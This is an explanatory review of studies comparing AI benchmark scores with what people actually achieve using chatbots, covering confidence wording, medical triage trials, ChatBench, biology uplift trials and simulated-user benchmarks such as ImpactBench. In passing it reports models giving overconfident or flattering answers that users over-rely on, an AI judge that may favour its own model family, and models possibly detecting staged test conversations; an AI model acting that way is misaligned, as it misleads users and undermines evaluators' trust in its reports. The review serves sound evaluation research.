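*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o for trivia. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' answers and ordinary explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

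The models' internal confidence distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People might overestimate accuracy less on everyday questions.

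In the second set, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". More certain wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answers, but longer explanations did not help them identify which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

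Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

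Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person has a better alternative. These participants had only their own knowledge and the model's reply, whereas a bank customer could phone an adviser. The study tested wording rather than a benchmark score. It also measured the calibration of three models, but that is too few to show whether people judge better-calibrated models more accurately.

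### The same phrase in different settings

Individual phrases that express confidence or doubt strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

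*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effect of a phrase also depends on its setting. In a question-and-answer game, participants saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, but not the answer. If they relied on the agent, they won points when it was right and lost points when it was wrong. They could instead choose to look up the answer later, which neither won nor lost points. The points did not affect their pay. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

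One experiment compared an agent that was usually very confident with one that was usually unsure. Both also used the same moderately confident phrases, and people relied on these phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the unsure agent. Yet people rated the unsure agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35), and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. Anyone using these questionnaire results to predict which agent's moderately confident answers people relied on more would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

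People also relied on moderately confident phrases more often in mathematics and algebra questions (58% to 60% of the time) than in questions on philosophy, religion and law (50% to 53%).

In the third experiment, one agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, this increased reliance by only 1.7 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent, a much larger difference. But that figure compares participants who formed different impressions of the same agent, so it does not show that making an agent seem more competent would increase reliance by that much.

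These experiments also tested wording and setting rather than a benchmark score. But they show how a calibration score could miss differences in how much users rely on a model. Two models that are equally accurate when they use the phrase "pretty sure" would get the same score, even if users relied on that phrase more with one model because of the rest of its output.

Hiding the answers isolated the effect of the wording, but real users can read an answer, judge whether it makes sense and ask questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), live conversations with AI advisers were substantially more persuasive than static hints, so results from single phrases may not apply to a chat.

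### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. In their main experiment, 308 Americans answered difficult yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. This table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, with the overall rate averaged from the published figures:

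| Added to the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

People accepted answers at similar overall rates whether the replies had sources alone or nothing added, but they accepted wrong answers 10 percentage points less often when they had sources. As with the two savings chatbots, the overall rate does not reflect the difference in harm.

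People often agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. Some participants would probably have given the same wrong answer without Theta, so agreement is not a pure measure of reliance.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Whether that is good for users depends on how accurate the system is. With two possible answers, the chance that a person ends up with the right one is:

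accuracy × agreement when right + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − agreement when wrong)

For a system that is right half the time, this gives 52.6% with sources alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, explanations would do better, at 72.1% against 69.2% for sources. A benchmark that always rewarded sources over explanations would therefore favour the wrong design for the more accurate system, although people would still accept more of that system's wrong answers with explanations than with sources.

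Theta's sources were also real and relevant, unlike many chatbot sources. Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked on one, and some said links made an answer seem more credible. Poor sources might therefore increase reliance on wrong answers, but the experiment did not test this.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not randomly assign which answers had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

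### Hedges in the right places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. When the researchers added hedges only where an AI partner was wrong, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed.

The researchers could do this because they knew which statements were wrong. When the system used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell less, from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of the correct statements it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Neither result was statistically significant, and the experiment was small, with 36 hedged errors even in the first version. Still, the experiment comes closer to testing a score than the experiments on individual phrases do, because its two versions differed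 in a measurable property, the share of hedges that fell on errors.

Uncertainty displays can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) increased agreement with the AI system. Showing it for individual relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because the answer seemed to have been checked already. A developer could therefore make a model disclose more about its uncertainty and still make users less careful.

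Users can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using chatbots for health information reduced trust on every scale, including people's willingness to follow the advice. People's confidence in their own decisions about whether to rely on the advice did not change significantly. People with lower trust may reject more wrong answers, more right answers or both, so the drop in trust does not show that their reliance became more appropriate.

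### Warmth when facts are easy to check

A friendly tone can affect reliance even when users can check the facts. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The answers were either neutral or warm in tone. To make the warm answers, the researchers had a model rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words, then added a standard opening ("Amazing question!") and a friendly closing. Participants could search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

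People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Both versions gave the same answers, so differences in accuracy cannot explain this. However, the study tested one warm style, not a warmth score, and the emojis may have mattered more than the friendly words. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, self-reported reliance hardly differed between warmer and colder chatbots, but people may not notice when a friendly tone makes them less critical.

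Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others checked nothing. The same chatbot could therefore lead to very different rates of over-reliance at two banks with different customers. Participants who consulted other AI sources were more often right, while traditional web searches did not predict accuracy. But participants chose their own sources, so this does not show that a second chatbot is a better check than a search engine.

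### An early warning about trust ratings

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had found problems with measuring trust as a substitute for measuring how good people's decisions were. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied a simulated AI system that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. It explained its judgement either by showing photographs of similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

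In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, which researchers often used to evaluate explanations because it is simpler than studying real decisions. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation:

| | Photographs | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
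| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real decisions: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the photographs more in the proxy task but the ingredient lists more when making their own decisions. They caught more of the AI's errors with photographs. A designer who used the proxy task's accuracy results would have missed this advantage, and one who used the trust ratings from people's own decisions would have chosen the ingredient lists.

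Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it and accept the recommendation. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The comparison shows that neither trust nor decision quality can be used as a measure of the other, but it involves only two kinds of explanation, so it does not show that the two usually conflict. The trust that people placed in sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is likewise not a measure of how good their decisions were.

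### From wording to a ranking of models

No published study appears to have scored a range of models for calibration or honesty and then tested whether the scores predict how appropriately people rely on each model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that research on models' confidence typically uses expected calibration error (ECE) or similar measures rather than examining the decisions that follow.

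One experiment tested whether a measurable property of an AI system's confidence affects the quality of people's decisions. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an online card game in which 703 people made decisions with help from an AI model that gave its confidence. The researchers varied how well that confidence aligned with players' confidence in their own predictions.

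Suppose the AI is right in 90% of the cases where players feel sure and 50% of those where they feel unsure. If the two kinds of case are equally common and the AI always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its stated confidence is too low whenever players feel sure and too high whenever they feel unsure. In the experiment, a better fit between the AI's confidence and the players' own was associated with better decisions. Correcting the AI's confidence to match its accuracy at each level of players' confidence also improved decisions. The experiment used a simple AI model in a card game and did not compare chatbots.

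Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, came closer to comparing models. They prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer exam questions in five languages and to express certainty or doubt. The overconfidence rate is the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong. In a separate game, bilingual participants saw phrases in English and in French, German or Japanese, and chose whether to rely on them. The researchers multiplied the two rates to estimate "overreliance risk":

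| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o: overconfidence | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: overconfidence | 35.6% | 42.8% | 66.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: overreliance risk | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |

GPT-4o was slightly more overconfident in French than in Japanese, but its estimated risk was lower because people relied less on confident phrasing in French. A bank that compared only overconfidence rates would misjudge which customers faced the greater risk.

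The calculation cannot test whether overconfidence predicts reliance across models. Within each language, it multiplies every model's overconfidence rate by the same number, so the models' ranking cannot change. It also leaves out how often each model uses strong wording, and assumes that people rely on strongly worded answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. It would therefore miss the difference in the savings example, where customers followed 85% of Chatbot A's right advice and 10% of its wrong advice.

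## Knowledge tests and what people achieve with an AI's help

Researchers can give the same question to a model alone and to a person using that model, and mark both answers with the same key. This makes accuracy easier to compare between benchmarks and users than flattery or confidence. If knowledge scores were good predictors of how much a model helps people, the two sets of marks would at least be correlated.

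### Medical advice at home

Some of the researchers who reviewed 445 benchmarks tested this with medical advice in a preregistered trial of 1,298 adults in the UK (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about diet, lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

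The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as a success.

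The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios with no person involved:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| In conversation: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the user's answer (95% interval for the average number) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

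The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with the people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half. Of all answers about the level of care, 43% were right, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group.

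Three models are too few to estimate a correlation between scores and outcomes, but the trial does show how the differences between models changed when people used them. The published test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within about two percentage points of the control group on the level of care. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 therefore shrank to about three points at most between their users. On naming conditions, Llama 3 did best when tested alone, Command R+ did best in conversations with users, and GPT-4o's users gave the best answers. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a buyer who chose Llama 3 for its 99.2% score would have had no evident advantage.

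Part of the drop from 95% to about 34% may come from the scoring rule. Chatbot users listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more when working alone had more chances to match the doctors' list. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because people gave the answers in both groups.

### Where the information went

When users described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full text. Users then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. This second drop was larger than the first, so a model with more medical knowledge would not have prevented most of the failures.

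Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see how the first loss happened. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. A New York Times report, syndicated as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), describes someone who asked about severe stomach pains but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, although the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

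The models also made mistakes of their own. When two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital. The second person had added that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had. A doctor would normally ask about this, but the model did not. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

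For the second loss, the researchers compared the models' suggestions with users' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant, while 38.7% of the conditions in users' answers were relevant. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One participant justified a choice by writing that the AI "seemed pretty confident", which is a poor basis for deciding when to rely on it.

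In an earlier German trial, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people one of 27 descriptions of symptoms that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms into both tools themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

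The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. People can evidently use a program's advice to make better decisions, and badly written questions cannot explain why decisions did not improve with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's advice may have been no more accurate than people's first guesses, or people may have found it harder to use. In separate interviews with 24 people who tried one of the two systems, some were overwhelmed by the amount of information and others complained of generic replies.

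### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also tested whether models' scores on medical exam questions would have predicted their users' results. They took 236 questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with the success of the people who used it. The exam scores were higher than users' success at naming conditions in all 30 cases, and higher than their success at choosing care in 26. Exam scores and users' success were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

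This comparison mainly tests whether exam scores predict which medical problems users will handle well, because it covers ten problems but only three models. Some of the exam scores were very noisy. For example, only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario, so one more correct answer would raise that score by 17 percentage points. Such noise could hide a moderate correlation, but it does not explain why exam scores were consistently higher than users' results.

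The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both rates were much higher than the real participants', especially the rate for naming conditions.

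Simulated patients' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real users would struggle with. The researchers fitted a straight line for each model, predicting real users' success in a scenario from simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between simulated scores went with a 10-point difference between real ones. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order. The estimates are imprecise because each line is based on only ten scenarios. For example, the interval for GPT-4o's slope on level of care runs from 0.08 to 0.58.

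The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real participants differed in what they mentioned, how they phrased it and which advice they accepted, and ten copies of one model with the same instructions did not reproduce those differences. The researchers added the exam and simulation analyses after registering their plan, so they had more freedom in how they ran these than in the main trial.

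### The same exam, with and without a person

ChatBench applies the same idea to a general benchmark. Chang and colleagues took 396 questions on mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the main study, 650 people, paid 10 cents for each correct answer, answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others first had to give their own answer.

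Part of the difference between scores and users' results came from the way benchmarks are usually run. The standard method, which makes a model reply with a single letter, gave accuracy scores that differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the models answer freely, as they would for a user, and then extracted the chosen option, the difference fell to 10 points. A developer could therefore make the score more realistic without recruiting participants, although a substantial difference would remain.

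Even with free-text answers, the benchmark overstated the difference between the two models by a factor of three to five. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone. Among people using the models, the gap in accuracy was 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who first answered on their own. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, which is all a leaderboard is meant to do, but a bank deciding whether a larger model is worth its higher price also needs to know the size of the difference.

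The gap between the models shrank because GPT-4o's users did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, while Llama's users did worse on 39% and better on 44%. Llama's users did better more often partly because Llama, the weaker model, made more mistakes for them to catch. The chatbots still helped overall. When people answered on their own first, 54% of their wrong answers became right after they used a chatbot, and 10% of their right answers became wrong.

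Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the conversations to see how closely they resembled the benchmark. Only 34% consisted of the user entering the question almost word for word, getting an answer and submitting it. In the rest, users often asked something related but different, or left out a number that the model needed.

The researchers also examined more than 300 conversations in which users of GPT-4o gave a wrong final answer to a question that the model always answered correctly on its own. The model gave the user the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In most of these conversations, then, the user never received the right answer, whereas in the medical trial the larger loss came after the chatbot had given it. This may be because an exam question has one answer, which the user can easily copy, while the medical chatbots usually offered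 several possibilities and left the user to choose.

A model's accuracy alone was an even weaker predictor of how much it helped. Across questions, it correlated at only 0.26 or 0.27 with the improvement over people's unaided accuracy, depending on whether people answered on their own first. If most people can already answer a question, a model that always gets it right can't improve their accuracy much.

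Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user. It wrote a first message about the question, read the chatbot's reply, and then either continued the conversation or chose an answer. They trained one version on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. This table shows how well different methods predicted real users' accuracy across the test questions, as correlations:

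| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single-letter answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training on real conversations | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The simulated user without this training was a worse predictor than the model's free answers. Like the simulated patients in the medical trial, it rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it overestimated how well people would do. Training helped considerably, but for Llama the result was only slightly better than the free answers, which need no simulation. Chang and colleagues say even their best results leave much room for improvement. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation between questions. The training conversations also involved the same two chatbots as the test, so the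 test does not show that the simulator would work for a new model, which is where a developer would most want to use it.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Developers and governments also use knowledge tests to assess how dangerous a model is. A model that scores well on difficult biology questions might help an untrained person do harmful work. A test that overstates how much a model helps its users would overstate this risk, just as it would overstate the benefit in medicine. Two studies from 2026 measured what novices achieved with and without AI. Both let participants use several models, so neither shows whether a higher-scoring model helps people more.

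In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of written and coding tasks related to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten people without a scientific background worked on written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks under one of these two conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

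The paper reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of the two accuracies. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is a large improvement, and the group with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

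The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean the novices had acquired comparable expertise. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using AI. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early.

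Most participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to score higher, probably because the models were usually more accurate than the participants. The novices were also too confident. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 45%.

The outcome in this study was itself a test score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured practical work instead. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the work did not know which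 group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI group did so, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

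So few people completed the sequence that the main comparison is not very informative. The researchers had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with AI got through.

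To put the two studies on the same scale, the interval for the written tests can be converted to a ratio. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the success rate with AI is between 2.4 and 5.3 times the rate without it. This barely overlaps with the interval for the laboratory study, which suggests that AI helped much less in the laboratory. But a high success rate without AI limits how large the ratio can be. When 55% of people succeed at a task without AI, the rate cannot double. The participants, tasks and time allowed also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving from a written test to a laboratory.

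Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why knowledge scores may overstate practical help. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models gave good step-by-step guidance for some tasks but often made errors in others. Laboratory work also depends on tacit skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people acquire by watching and practising. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

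Using AI more did not clearly help, at least in cell culture, where neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images uploaded predicted success. Between the second and eighth weeks, belief in AI's usefulness fell among participants who had it, while the belief that it would have helped rose in the internet group. This suggests that asking people who lack a tool how much it would help them cannot replace a trial.

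### Will the gap close?

All these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The medical trial ran from August to October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean had argued that chatbots should gather information in this way, as doctors do. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people valued a chatbot that asked about their circumstances first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

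Better questions would mainly reduce the first of the two losses in the medical trial. If a chatbot's questions led it to mention a relevant condition 95% of the time, but users still named one only about half as often as the chatbot did, about 48% of users would succeed, roughly the same as in the control group. With fuller information, the chatbot might also make fewer wrong suggestions, which would make the user's choice easier. But to be clearly more useful than a search engine, it would also have to convey its best suggestion to the user.

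Newer models can still give poor advice even when the description of a case is complete. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

Users, like models, may improve, and some already do much better than the participants in the medical trial. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an AI model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, while those without one did so in 32.4%. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits. But even trained users may benefit little from AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI were only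 slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

The medical trial could also be misleading because participants were acting out somebody else's illness. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients can describe how a pain feels and answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They may also be frightened or in a hurry. They might therefore get more or less help than the participants did.

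Merali's experiments are the best evidence on whether people's results improve as models do. In these experiments, models trained with more computation improved the quality of translators' work, but not that of consultants, analysts and managers. The gap between a model's score and its users' results may therefore close for some tasks and widen for others.

No trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up is a larger trial in China that used a slightly older model. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial aimed to recruit 6,360 people, each using either DeepSeek or a search engine to assess one of 48 written cases. Data collection ended in July 2025, but the entry gives no results.

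Comparing trials over time would also require knowing which models they tested. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reviewed medical studies published since 2023 and found that only half of 58 randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the version used. Of the studies that compared models with one another, 83% did. Readers therefore often can't tell which version the patients or doctors in a trial used, though they usually can for a benchmark score.

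## Simulated users and AI judges as substitutes for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many developers test whole conversations with simulated users and AI judges instead. AnthroBench does this, and ImpactBench does it on a much larger scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpactBench's method in enough detail to show what each part contributes to a score.

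### From a persona to a pass rate

The ImpactBench team turned experts' concerns and existing benchmarks into 809 metrics. Each metric names one behaviour that a reader could spot in a conversation. Of these behaviours, 460 are desirable and 349 harmful. A score then takes four steps:

1. A language model writes three situations for each metric and adapts each one to a teenager and an adult. Every version has a persona, something the user wants, and a hidden aim of drawing out the failure.
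2. A second model plays the user for up to six turns. At set points it has to make a particular move, which the team calls an anchor.
3. A third model, the AI judge, receives the transcript and a definition of the behaviour, and decides whether the behaviour occurred.
4. Software converts the verdict into a pass or a fail, and averages the results into pass rates.

In one example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course. An anchor at the third turn could have the learner mention an approaching enrolment deadline. To pass, the chatbot must still invite the learner to weigh the options, not just write a comparison.

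Each of the ten models had six conversations per metric, 48,540 in total. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

One reason to simulate users is that it costs less. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5.33 on each conversation between a person and a chatbot mathematics tutor, and 9 cents on each simulated one. At those prices, ImpactBench's conversations would cost about $260,000 with people and $4,400 with simulated users. A developer can also repeat the whole test, with the same situations, for every new model.

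The other reason is ethical. ImpactBench includes conversations about suicide and psychosis, and half of its personas are teenagers. Researchers could not send distressed teenagers to a chatbot to find out whether it responds badly.

### Three separate checks

Researchers can check this kind of pipeline in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- **Judge agreement:** does the AI judge label a transcript as human raters would?
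- **User realism:** does the simulated user behave as a person would in the same situation?
- **Outcome prediction:** do models with better scores have better effects on people?

An AI judge could label every transcript correctly even if no real person would ever have had those conversations. Simulated customers also have no savings to lose, so even conversations indistinguishable from real ones don't measure how the AI affects users.

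Ten of the ImpactBench project's own experts reviewed 87 verdicts from its AI judge. They agreed with 70 (80.5%), disagreed with six and were unsure about 11. The experts assessed the judge's verdicts rather than labelling the transcripts from scratch, which may have made agreement more likely.

Nineteen outside experts judged conversations on 18 of the 809 metrics, and the AI judge matched the majority in 83.3% of cases. Only four of those metrics had several reviewers per conversation, with nine conversations per metric, so the figure seems to come from 36 conversations. If so, its 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%. On these four metrics, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, and least often about whether a chatbot had supported the user's learning.

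On seven metrics about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every conversation, which looks more like a fault in the test than in the models. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the definitions and verdicts before attributing the failures to the models alone.

The AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test. It ranked second best on both desirable and harmful behaviours, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra. The two may really have behaved best, but Luna may also have favoured its own family. Using a judge from another company could test for this, which having Luna mark the same transcripts again cannot do.

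There is less evidence that the simulated users are realistic. The project's experts rated 81.4% of 86 simulated conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but no real users went through the same situations for comparison. The experts also judged that 70.9% of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. Anchors make the conversations more alike and so easier to compare, but a real learner might accept the first answer and leave. The team also could not rule out that the models detected that the conversations were staged.

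ImpactBench has no evidence yet on outcome prediction, as MIT Media Lab acknowledges.

### Ratings from simulated users

The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from SimulatorArena. Dou and colleagues had 107 people work through mathematics problems or write documents in 909 conversations with nine models. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the users in the same tasks, and a second copy of the model rated the conversations.

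With only basic instructions, GPT-4o did not simulate students convincingly. Its messages in the tutoring task averaged 90 words, while people's averaged 16. The researchers then gave it a profile of each real user, covering traits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification. With these profiles, its tutoring messages averaged 24 words, and the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

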